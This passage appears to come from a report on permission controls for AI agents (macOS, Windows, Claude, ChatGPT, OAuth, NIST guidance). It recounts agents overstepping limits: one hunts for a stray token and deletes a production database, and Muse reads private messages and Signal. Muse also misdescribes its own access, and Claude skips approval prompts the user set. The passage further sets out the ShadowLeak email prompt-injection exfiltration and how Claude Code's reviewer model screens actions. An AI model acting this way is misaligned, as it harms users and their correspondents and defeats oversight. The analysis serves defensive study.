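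The second weakness was that the API deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. Railway's web dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours and let users undo them. When Crane complained, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had "evals" for it, meaning tests of how an AI system behaves. Railway ran those tests on its own agent, which also had to submit destructive changes for the user's review. Cursor's agent called the API directly, so none of these safeguards applied.

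People had already made much the same mistake. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, reports that a customer deleted the wrong one of two volumes on 13 April, through the same API command, and lost a production database. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), issued on 1 May, says that a human hesitates before a bad command while an agent calls the next tool. That is partly true, but this customer still deleted the wrong volume, and Railway had seen the problem eleven days before the PocketOS deletion.

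The third weakness was in the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and he quotes its documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes them all. Railway's *Backups* documentation page describes daily, weekly and monthly backups, with the monthly ones kept for 89 days. A long history of backups helps if somebody damages a few records, but not if one command deletes the volume and every backup in it.

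Abdelwahab gives a different account. He writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway separately keeps offsite disaster backups for every customer. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery. PocketOS could not see or restore a recent copy itself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. The employee who answered the forum post on 13 April did not mention offsite copies, and a customer can hardly plan around a backup that only the provider can access, even if it works.

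### The change that would have saved the data

Applying the dashboard's existing 48-hour deletion delay to the API was the change most certain to have prevented the loss. Crane told Railway about the deletion within ten minutes, so he could have cancelled it during the delay, and PocketOS would have kept every booking. The delay would have worked regardless of which token the agent found or what it believed about staging. It would also have helped the customer on the forum, who was authorised to delete volumes but chose the wrong one.

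Each alternative to a delay has a weakness. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, which is better than having to undo it, but the agent might have found a more powerful token in another file. Backups stored elsewhere would have saved most of the data, but not changes made since the last copy. Asking the caller to type the volume's name would have achieved little, because an agent can type a name. Crane wants confirmation through a channel that the agent can't complete, such as a text message or an email. That could have worked here, but unlike a delay, it would also interrupt scripts that rely on the API running commands unattended.

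Within days, Railway changed its API so that deletions of volumes and their backups now wait 48 hours. The delay is a hard boundary, but it only helps if somebody notices in time and the agent's token can't also shorten the wait. It wouldn't have helped if the agent had used the token to read customer records and post them publicly. Nobody could have undone that, so the token itself still matters.

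### Limiting what a found token can do

In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that early users of agents are repeating old mistakes in identity management. They list sharing credentials with agents, issuing long-lived tokens, granting broad access, running agents under a person's local account, and relying too much on human approval. At least the long-lived tokens, broad access and use of a person's local account appear to describe PocketOS.

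They argue against long-lived tokens because an ordinary token does not prove who is presenting it, and the longer it stays valid, the more chances the wrong program has to pick it up. A token that expired an hour after somebody changed a domain would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Abdelwahab's example of short-lived access is Railway's own connection service for agents. The user signs in through a browser and picks which projects the agent may reach, and no token stays on the disk. He also claims that an agent can't go rogue there because it has a fixed set of tools. That is too strong, since an agent can still choose the wrong tool in a project it is allowed to use.

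NIST recommends limiting each token to the access needed and the service it is meant for, which is the principle of least privilege. It points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets a program ask for a specific permission when it needs it. In PocketOS's case, that might have been permission to change one domain on one service. Someone still has to define the permissions in enough detail, but this is easy for domain management because the job is narrow and known in advance.

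The agent would not have found the credential if secrets had been kept out of files it could read. NIST notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. This is hard to avoid on a developer's machine, because command-line tools need to get their tokens from somewhere, and an agent running under the developer's account can usually read the same places. Credential brokering is one solution. Another is a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files, network and privileges a program can use. If PocketOS had run the agent in a sandbox containing only the files for its task, the agent could not have read the unrelated file that held the credential.

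### A separate identity for each agent

NIST's broadest recommendation is to treat agents as "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The main reason is accountability. If an agent uses an employee's account, the logs show only that the employee's credentials were used to perform an action. They may not show which steps the person requested and which the agent chose. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns as AI agents act* (2026) describes this problem in more detail.

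A separate identity also lets a service treat an agent differently from its user. Railway's API could not do this, because the request from Cursor's agent looked like one from a script that PocketOS had written. If the agent had used its own identity, Railway could have let it restart a test server but required a person to approve the deletion of a production volume. Because of approval fatigue, which NIST also warns about, this kind of approval makes most sense for rare and irreversible actions such as deleting a production volume.

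But giving the agent its own identity would not have been enough at PocketOS. An agent with a properly limited account could still have found and used the domain token, and Railway would again have seen PocketOS's credentials. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. One partial answer is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the sender of a token to prove that it also holds a matching cryptographic key, so a token copied from a file fails without the key. This works well against a thief on another computer, but less well against an agent on the same one, which may be able to read the key too.

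Separate identities for agents are also harder to introduce for consumers than for companies. A company can register the agents it runs and issue their credentials, but a shop or an airline has little control over the agents its customers use. If a customer has shared a password with an agent, the business may not be able to tell the agent from a person. NIST says that standards for linking an agent's credentials to its user's identity are still at an early stage, and that people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

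## macOS Full Disk Access and Meta's Muse

A program that runs under a person's account can usually read that person's files, and the agent at PocketOS found its token in one such file. Apple's macOS restricts access to some private data. Apps need the user's consent to open files in the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, in iCloud Drive and on network drives, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) lists separate protections for photos, contacts, calendars, the camera and the microphone.

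Full Disk Access is a single permission that removes most limits on which files an app can access. *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) explains that it opens every file on the computer, including the data of other apps such as Mail, Messages and Safari, as well as backups and some administrative settings. Permission for a single folder is much narrower. An app with access only to Documents can't read Downloads or the database where Messages keeps conversations.

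An app cannot give itself Full Disk Access; the user has to turn it on in System Settings. Apple made this fairly easy. According to International Business Times UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access*, when an app tries to read a protected file, macOS refuses and can then add the app to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off. The developer then only has to persuade the user to turn on the switch.

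Like a browser, macOS can treat a user's choice of a file in a dialog as permission for the app to open it, as Apple explained in a 2018 developer session transcribed by Nonstrict. But a user who turns on Full Disk Access doesn't choose a particular file, and shows only that they wanted the app to work.

### A permission made for backup programs

Apple created Full Disk Access so that backup apps could work, according to Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*. The permission is consistent with least privilege for a backup program, because the job requires every file. The program also behaves predictably, copying a hospital letter the same way as a holiday photo, without using what the letter says.

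An agent with Full Disk Access can read a letter, understand it and act on it. Shivam gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an invoice, check an email, compare the two with a spreadsheet and draft a reply. The task needs perhaps three items, but the agent has to work out which ones and can look anywhere on the disk to find them. Its mistakes, or instructions planted in one of the files, can affect everything else on the disk.

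The permission can also extend to more programs than the user expects. If a user gives it to Terminal, the Mac's app for typing commands, every command-line tool run there gets it too, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026). This presumably includes a coding agent started from Terminal, even if the user granted the permission months earlier for something else. Until macOS 27, a program with Full Disk Access could also change the user's other privacy settings. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* notes that Apple has since moved the database that holds them.

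### Jason Aten and row 187,462

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and can also work with a user's phone and Mac. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promised that each person decides how much access Muse gets.

Jason Aten, a technology columnist at Inc. magazine, installed Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he uses to test agents. On 19 September, without being asked, Muse sent him a notification proposing a column. The idea came from a conversation he was having in Messages with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, and Muse also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes him as saying he remembered explicitly choosing not to share his messages.

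When Aten asked Muse how it knew, it replied that it had seen notifications on the Mac's screen and had no access to his chat history. But he found that Muse's message syncing was on and had reached row 187,462 of his Messages database. He didn't know how many messages that represented, but it was clearly more than a few notifications.

Meta replied on 30 September that Muse cannot read Messages unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse, which lets the agent use the app on the user's behalf. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs admitted that Muse had described its access wrongly, but Meta did not admit to any unauthorised access. Volný's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, a Czech account of the dispute, reports Aten's answer that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear in the setting's list.

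The best technical evidence favours Meta. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside a sandbox. The code could not read the Messages database without Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to go through Terminal, to check whether Muse could have borrowed another program's permission, and macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. These results make a simple bypass unlikely, but they don't show what the settings were on Aten's Mac in September.

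Muse's absence from the list, which Aten pointed out, is harder to explain. If macOS was adding apps to the list after refusing them access, Muse should have appeared there even if its attempt to read the messages had failed. Its absence would mean that macOS had neither granted nor refused it access, which is hard to reconcile with a sync that had reached row 187,462. Volný's remaining possibilities are that Aten gave the permission and forgot, that the settings screen was faulty, that the row number was misinterpreted, or that there was a real bug. Nobody has published an independent examination of the Mac, so the question remains open.

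It matters a good deal whether Aten turned on the switches, but there is a problem even if, as Meta says, he turned on both. He would then have given Muse standing permission, and it later decided by itself to use a private conversation as material for a column. When he tried to find out what it had read, it gave him a false answer. As with the confession at PocketOS, an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence, so the user needs a record that the agent doesn't write.

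### Reading Signal through the screen

Meta's two switches also did not cover every way of reading messages. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She said she had not given Muse access to other apps.

Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, to see how this could happen. When they asked Muse on a Mac to read Signal messages, it combined the accessibility and screenshot permissions it had received during setup, rather than using Meta's connector tool. Apple's accessibility tools, which are meant to help people with disabilities operate their computers, let a program read and control what is on the screen. On Android, Muse read the messages through its permission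 to see notifications. The iPhone blocked the same requests.

Meta called the examples it was shown isolated incidents and said that Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That may be literally true of the Mac test. But a user who lets an agent see the screen to help with a form has probably not thought about whether that permission also covers Signal. The agent, or the software around it, decided that it did.

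This route does not explain Aten's case well, because screenshots would not normally leave a sync marker deep in a database. But it does show that checking the Full Disk Access list is not enough to tell whether an agent can read private messages.

### The other person in the conversation

On 2 October, days after the Muse dispute, Apple told developers that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. It promised controls that would require "very explicit user action". Apple did not name Muse. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that several desktop agents, including OpenClaw and Dots, often encourage users to turn on the permission.

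Apple also pointed out that a user who exposes a messaging app exposes the people they write to, a problem that a better prompt can't address. Robles and Aten's editor had no say in whether Muse read what they wrote. Encryption would not have helped them, because messages are readable once they arrive on the recipient's computer. Fortune (2026) reports the same objection to a ChatGPT plug-in that reads Messages on a Mac, which one critic compares to installing spyware. OpenAI says ChatGPT opens the messages only after a request that specifically seeks information from them. If that limit holds, it rules out unprompted suggestions like the one Aten received, but the user's correspondents still have no say.

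Some protection for them could come from outside the user's settings. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants apps to be able to declare themselves off-limits to agents and operating systems to enforce this. Users who want an agent's help with their own messages would then be unable to get it. Regulators can also restrict how the data is used after an agent collects it. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* reports that Ireland's data protection authority got X to stop training AI on other people's data collected by its agent, such as holiday photos sent to a friend who uses it.

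### What Apple changed in macOS 27.3

Apple introduced the new controls on 16 November in the second beta (test version) of macOS 27.3. They apply to all apps that request these permissions, not only to AI agents. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) and International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* describe most of the controls. The third beta, released on 30 November, added fuller prompts for what Apple calls Private Folders.

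| Control | What the user decides | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Warning screen for Full Disk Access | Whether to open the whole disk | Which files to read, when, and what to do with them |
| Private Folders | Whether to open one protected folder, such as the one that holds Messages | Which items in that folder to read, when, and what to do with them |
| System & App Protection Override, a separate settings menu for automation | Which other apps the agent may control, for example Mail but not Messages | What to do inside those apps |
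| Ask each time | Whether to allow each access | When to request access, and what to do with the data it gets |
| Menu bar indicator | Nothing in advance, but the user can see when one app is controlling another | Everything the permission allows |

According to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*, the warning screen states that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app, and the user must review a list of consequences, including that the app could read, change, delete and export everything. The Private Folders prompt is more informative. Pplware's *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* reports that before an app gets into the Mail or Messages folder, macOS shows how many emails or messages are there and how old the oldest is, and warns that future ones are included. A user who sees a six-figure number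 of messages can understand the decision much better than one who sees a switch labelled "Full Disk Access".

The changes apply only to new requests, so apps that already have broad access keep it. Reuters wrote that the update effectively closed the route into Signal, but it presumably doesn't protect people who gave Muse the old permissions and never review them. Developers of backup programs and assistive software can also apply to keep the earlier behaviour in new installations.

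macOS 27.3 was still in beta on 4 December, when Pandey (2026) described it in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*. The general release is due later that month, and details may change. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that the third beta also removed some hidden settings that had let testers turn off the new protections.

### A better prompt, and the decisions after it

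Whether these controls would have helped Aten depends on how Muse got access. If he granted it and forgot, the new screens would probably have stopped him, or he would at least have remembered them. If a bug gave Muse access, no prompt would have appeared, so better wording would have made no difference.

The harder case is a user who knowingly grants the permission for a good reason. Suppose the tenant from the rental application reads an accurate prompt and lets an agent into Messages to find a previous landlord's address, which it does. Two weeks later, the agent reads a conversation about the tenant's health and mentions it in an email to the new landlord. The tenant's decision was well informed, but it did not control what the agent later chose to read and share. The agent broke no operating system rule, because it had permission to read the folder.

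Folder and app limits help here because they are hard boundaries. If the tenant had allowed access only to Documents, the agent could not have used that permission to open Messages. But Messages keeps every conversation in a single folder, so this kind of limit can't give the agent the conversation with the landlord without also giving it the one with the doctor.

Asking the user each time comes closest to controlling an agent's later decisions. It suits an agent that needs Messages once a month. An agent like Muse, which looks for things to suggest, would need access constantly, and users would soon develop approval fatigue. Some testers already find the menu bar indicator annoying, even though it requires no response. Also, the operating system can identify which app is requesting a folder, but it can't reliably determine which task the request is for.

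*macOS 27.3*, an article on the German site ifun.de, reports that Mac developers have proposed narrower permissions, such as read-only access, access that expires automatically, and a way to exclude particular folders. Expiry seems especially useful for agents. If the tenant's permission had lasted an hour, the agent could have found the address but would have had no access two weeks later. Expiry would not remove anything the agent had already copied or remembered.

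The agent's own software has to provide most of the control over individual actions, because it has the details of the task. Muse has a component called Sentinel, which allows a proposed action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that permissions can be limited to one task, service, transaction or period. These limits are closer to what the user needs. But in the Signal test, Muse bypassed the connector that was supposed to let users control access, so users have some reason to want limits enforced by someone other than Meta.

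### Separate accounts for agents in Windows

Microsoft is developing a different arrangement for Windows 11, according to Shivam, in which an agent can run under its own standard account instead of the user's. The agent starts with limited permissions and receives only the resources the user explicitly provides. It works in an agent workspace, a separate environment with limited access to the user's desktop activity. Microsoft is also building contained versions of the programs that connect models to tools and files, and these would run under a separate agent account too.

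Giving an agent its own Windows account follows NIST's advice to give each agent its own identity, and it resembles the sandboxes that some coding agents use. On the Mac, by contrast, an agent runs as the user, and Apple adds protections around particular data. The separate Windows account has no access to the user's folders by default, so the agent should not come across a stray token there. As of October 2026, Microsoft was still developing these controls, so there was little evidence of how well they worked in ordinary use.

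A separate account helps only if the user keeps private data out of it. Aten had given his test agents an entire separate computer, but it had his messages on it. Likewise, a Windows user who shares the documents folder with an agent's account lets the agent decide which documents to use.

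## Permission settings for connected tools in Claude and ChatGPT

An operating system can protect files on a computer, but much of what people want an agent to use, such as email, calendars and shared documents, is on other companies' servers. Claude and ChatGPT reach these services through connectors (OpenAI now calls them apps), which give an agent access through the user's account. The user approves a connector once, and after that the agent chooses when to use it. Settings determine which uses still need the user's approval, but two researchers found in mid-2026 that the settings did not always work as their names suggested.

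### One sign-in, many requests

Connectors to personal accounts generally use OAuth, the standard that Railway also supported. For Gmail, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The user clicks "Connect", and Claude or ChatGPT sends them to Google's sign-in page. They type their password there, so the agent never sees it.
2. Google lists the permissions that the connector wants, called scopes, such as reading mail or sending it. The user accepts or refuses.
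3. If the user accepts, Google issues a one-time code, which the connector exchanges for an access token limited to those scopes. The connector usually gets a second token too, which it uses to obtain a new access token when the first expires, so the connection can last for months.
4. In later conversations, the agent decides which requests to make, and the connector sends the token with each one. Google checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover that kind of request.

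The user gives explicit consent in step 2. This creates a standing grant, and the agent then makes the access decisions in step 4.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for linking models to outside tools. A program called an MCP server gives the model a list of tools, such as "search messages" or "create draft", with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server carries out the request. ChatGPT's apps also use MCP, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps*.

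A single connector can give the agent many tools to choose from. Rentman, which makes software for managing equipment, crews and projects, offers 55 through its connector. The agent may also choose which connectors to use. Anthropic's *Manage Claude's tool access* (2026) explains that, by default, Claude loads the ones that seem to fit the conversation. The user doesn't have to name an app for Claude to use it.

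### What the token allows and what the task needs

If the tenant connects Gmail so an agent can find the previous landlord's address, the token for reading mail covers the whole mailbox, including messages that arrive after the task ends. Google can't tell that the tenant only wanted an address, so its check in step 4 passes for every message.

Anthropic tells users that Claude inherits their permissions in a connected service, so it can do only what they could do there, and OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes the same rule for ChatGPT. This rule stops an employee from using the agent to open a colleague's private folder, but it doesn't limit the agent to the access its current task needs. The rule may not hold if a company builds a custom connector around one shared credential, because the agent can then reach whatever that credential gives access to. An employee could use such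 a connector to get data they have no right to see, much as Hardy's user got the compiler to write to the billing file.

Users can narrow an agent's access in its own software after connecting a service. Hartherz warns in *Claude*, a short guide for developers, that connecting a service by the guide's method gives Claude full permissions. A user who wants read-only access then has to open Claude's settings and block the tools that write or delete. The token still permits writing and deleting, so this protection depends on Anthropic's software blocking those requests.

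### Five products tested in May and June 2026

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested how permission settings worked in five products: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for longer jobs such as sorting files and preparing documents. They set up new accounts and granted a few permissions, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder on the computer. Then they asked the agents to do tasks that the settings should have allowed, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks in a new session under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agents had lost access.

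The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The researchers' most surprising result was that Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected. According to the browser's log, Claude had marked the request as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this on at least three occasions in June and July, and told Anthropic on 2 July.

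Michael and Roesner conclude that a model was sometimes approving actions in the user's place. They could not see the product's internal workings, but the log confirms that Claude skipped the approval prompt. Inferring the user's approval seems reasonable here, because the researchers had asked for an email and a draft is not sent to anyone. But a user who selects "Needs approval" wants to check the action personally, and Claude did not tell the user that it had stopped asking. The user also could not turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool altogether.

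ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, asked before every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. This gave users control but constantly interrupted them, which tends to cause approval fatigue. Makers of connectors also have an incentive to stop these prompts. Audiense, whose product connects to Claude, shows customers how to switch from "Always ask" to "Always allow" so that Claude won't interrupt them.

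ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. The agent could open Gmail there without the approval a connector would have required. Similarly, in the Signal test, Muse read messages from the screen instead of using its connector. Restricting a Gmail connector does little good if the agent can reach the same mailbox through a signed-in browser.

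Codex asked for approval by default and had an optional automatic reviewer. The user could switch the reviewer on or off, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

Overall, Michael and Roesner object that users had to choose between frequent prompts and a model's judgement that they could neither inspect nor adjust. The products did let people change most of their choices later, whereas only six of the 21 research systems in the same paper clearly allowed this.

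### What the settings do now

Both companies have since changed their settings. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three modes, which combine with a separate setting for each connector tool. The table shows what happens when Claude tries to use a tool.

| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Claude uses it | Claude uses it with no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Claude uses it |
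| Needs approval | Claude asks | Claude uses it unless an automated check flags the action as risky | Claude uses it |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| Blocked | Claude can't use it | Claude can't use it | Claude can't use it |

"Needs approval" now leads to a prompt in only one of the three modes. Anthropic is making Auto the default on its individual paid plans and its Team plan, as part of extending automatic approval from its coding agent to its other apps. In effect, the behaviour that Michael and Roesner found is becoming standard. Anthropic now documents it, and users can switch to Manual, but the label is still misleading because someone who selects "Needs approval" and never looks at the mode will probably expect to be asked.

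The risk grows as connectors gain new abilities. Claude can now send Gmail messages as well as draft them, according to *Claude can now send Gmail emails* (Tom's Guide), which recommends approving each message.

The new "Always ask" setting fills the gap that Michael and Roesner identified, though Anthropic is still rolling it out. Anthropic gives sending email as an example of when to use it. The setting covers only the selected tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking. If the user later clicks "Always allow" for the tool or its group, perhaps on a phone, that choice overrides it. The user's answer also replaces the automated check for that tool, so if the user approves without reading, nothing else checks the action. Anthropic writes that Claude "is built to ask", which leaves it unclear whether ordinary code enforces the prompt. Michael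 and Roesner found a difference between a setting's name and its effect, so another test is needed to show that this one works as described.

ChatGPT has moved towards fewer prompts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options, though not every account or app has all of them:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads anything from the app or changes anything in it.
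- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT go ahead when OpenAI's system rates an action as low-risk. Riskier actions may lead to a prompt or a refusal.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for supported actions.

The standard account-wide menu leaves out "Allow all actions", so a user can normally choose it only for a particular app or account. This seems sensible, because it prevents one careless click from allowing all actions in every connected service. OpenAI says that actions such as sending messages, deleting files, making purchases and sharing health or financial information may need more review, but if a user chooses "low-risk", OpenAI's system decides whether each action qualifies.

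These options apply to connected apps. They presumably don't restrict how ChatGPT uses an account it opens in a browser, so they would not have applied to what Michael and Roesner saw in agent mode.

Anthropic gives organisations firmer controls than it gives individuals. An owner on a Team or Enterprise plan can let Claude search email but not send it, and members can't override that. In Cowork, Anthropic by default ignores members' "Always allow" choices for tools that can change data, so members have to approve those tools for each task. If a connector doesn't label a tool as read-only, Cowork treats it as able to change data. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default. Most custom connectors don't label their tools, so members will see some unnecessary prompts, but a missing label can't give the agent more freedom.

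### Taking access back

Changing a permission setting doesn't cancel the token. OpenAI warns that users have to disconnect the account to end ChatGPT's access, and that the outside service may have its own control for unlinking it. If the tenant switches Gmail to "Always ask" after finding the landlord's address, the connection to the whole mailbox still exists. Disconnecting Gmail ends the connector's access to future messages, but ChatGPT has separate controls for memory and data retention, so information the agent has already read may remain.

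Access to local folders was harder to withdraw. Michael and Roesner found that once they had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, they could not revoke that permission within the app. A new session started without it, but the old session kept it if they reopened that session from the app's history, although the original prompt had suggested otherwise. The only ways they found to revoke the permission permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where those existed, or to uninstall the app.

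New Cowork tasks on individual paid plans have run on Anthropic's servers since 6 October, and they reach the user's files through the desktop app. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that a cloud session can open only the folders the user has connected, and only while the app is running. The software checks each local file against the user's permissions before the session uses it. In every mode, Claude must ask before permanently deleting a file.

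Neither of Anthropic's two Cowork guides explains how to disconnect a single folder. Users can delete an old task, which presumably ends its access. The missing instructions could still matter for tasks that people started on their own computers before 6 October, because those continue to run there.

### Fixed categories in Claude in Chrome

A company can decide in advance that some kinds of action always need approval and that others are always forbidden, instead of relying on the user to choose a setting for every tool. Anthropic does this for Claude in Chrome, its browser agent. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* gives two lists that apply in every mode.

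Claude must get explicit permission before it:

- changes permission settings
- grants authorizations
- enters potentially sensitive information into a website
- permanently deletes files, emails or messages.

Claude must never:

- make purchases or financial transactions, or carry out trades
- create accounts
- handle sensitive credit card or ID data
- download files from untrusted sources
- give investment or financial advice
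- modify system files
- complete instructions that come from emails or web content.

An earlier version of Anthropic's guide listed permanent deletion among the actions Claude was forbidden to take. Claude can now delete items permanently if the user approves. This lets people use it to empty a cluttered mailbox, but they have to judge the approval prompt correctly.

Fixed categories apply whether or not the agent thinks the task needs the action. If the tenant's agent decides that the rental form requires a bank account number, it still has to ask before typing one in, and the tenant can know this before starting. The lists are crude, since they forbid even a purchase that the user wants, but this is probably acceptable for rare and serious actions.

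How well these protections work depends on what enforces them. Ordinary code can recognise some of these actions, such as a visit to a known payment page, but it can't easily recognise "instructions from emails or web content", because intent collision makes them look like part of the user's task. Claude shared a Google Drive in Zenity's attack, which looks like a change to permissions, so at least part of the protection was a soft boundary at the time.

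The lists also barely cover reading. An agent can read every message on a site the user has approved without triggering any of these rules.

### ShadowLeak: one email and a connected mailbox

An attack that the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025 shows how much harm can result from read permission. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that OpenAI launched in February 2025 to search many sources and write a report. Users could connect Gmail so that the agent could draw on their messages as well as the web.

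Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which an outsider emails the victim instructions for the Deep Research agent, formatted so that a person won't notice them. When the victim later asks the agent to do work that involves their inbox, it reads the planted email along with the others, follows the instructions, and sends private data from the mailbox to the attacker. The victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything.

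Google's check could not have caught this, because the user had authorized the connection, the token was valid, and the request called for reading mail. The agent decided to send the data out. The data left from OpenAI's servers and never passed through the user's computer, so security software there or on an employer's network could not have inspected or stopped it.

Radware's researchers reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to The Hacker News (2025).

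Most of the permission settings described above would have done little against this attack. The victim wanted the agent to read the mailbox, so they would have approved a prompt asking for permission. Blocking the tools that send or delete email would not have helped, because the agent didn't need Gmail to get the data out. A read-only token would not have helped either, because the attack only needed read access to the mailbox.

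The ShadowLeak attack needed the agent to read a stranger's text and to have a way of sending data out. Anthropic's advice on Cowork similarly recommends considering what Claude can read together with what it can do. A user, or the company behind the agent, can therefore stop an attack like ShadowLeak by cutting off web access while the agent works on private mail. OpenAI now states that some connected sources restrict external web access and that, where web search is available, information from the conversation may help formulate a search. This is often useful. For example, an agent checking a landlord's references has to search for a name it found in an email. But some private information can then leave the conversation in the normal course of a task, so someone has to decide which searches are acceptable.

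## Claude Code's auto mode: a second model approves the action

Cowork's Auto mode relies on an automated check that Anthropic first built for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, where it can read files, run commands and reach the network. It originally asked for approval before almost every command and file change. Developers who got tired of this could run the agent in a sandbox, which takes some work to configure, or switch off the permission checks, which is dangerous. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode as a middle option. A second model, the reviewer model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, approves or blocks the actions the agent proposes, and Claude Code rarely asks the user.

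### How Claude Code decides whether to run an action

In March Anthropic described these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules the user has set for particular commands. It also lets the agent use a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching text. In auto mode it ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows every shell command, because they would keep the most dangerous commands away from the reviewer.
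2. It lets the agent create and edit files inside the project folder. Developers can inspect these edits later through version control, and reviewing each one would slow down routine work.
3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, connected tools and changes to files outside the project. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
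4. If the quick answer is to block, the same model looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it blocks the action, Claude receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way round the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent is trying to run and their inputs. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they might mislead the reviewer, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it.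 The reviewer doesn't see the file, but it can still block the tool call because the user never mentioned sending out passwords.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. When it was given the explanations and results, it did worse at catching overeager actions. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

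Hossen's server check also compared each request with what the user had said, and it worked well because the test tasks named the permitted action. A model can make the same comparison when the request is vaguer, though less reliably. But the reviewer isn't given tool results, so if a user asks Claude to cancel a job and Claude looks up the job's number, the reviewer can't check whether the number came from the lookup or Claude invented it.

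A separate screen scans web pages, files and other tool results for injected text before Claude reads them, and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. Claude may still follow injected text that the screen misses or flags, but the attacker then has to get the resulting action past the reviewer.

Ordinary code enforces the reviewer's decision, so the agent can't ignore a refusal. Claude Code holds each reviewed action until it has an answer and, according to Anthropic's current documentation, denies the action if no usable answer arrives. Auto mode is still a soft boundary, because the answer comes from a model's judgement.

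### How the reviewer infers authorization

The reviewing model checks whether the user authorized an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and searched for other access tokens. The user presumably wanted the task finished, and another token might have let the agent finish it. But the user hadn't offered one, and a token found this way could belong to a different job, so the reviewer is meant to block the search. At PocketOS, a reviewer applying the same rules could have intervened when the agent went looking for a token, and again when it tried to delete a volume that nobody had asked it to delete.

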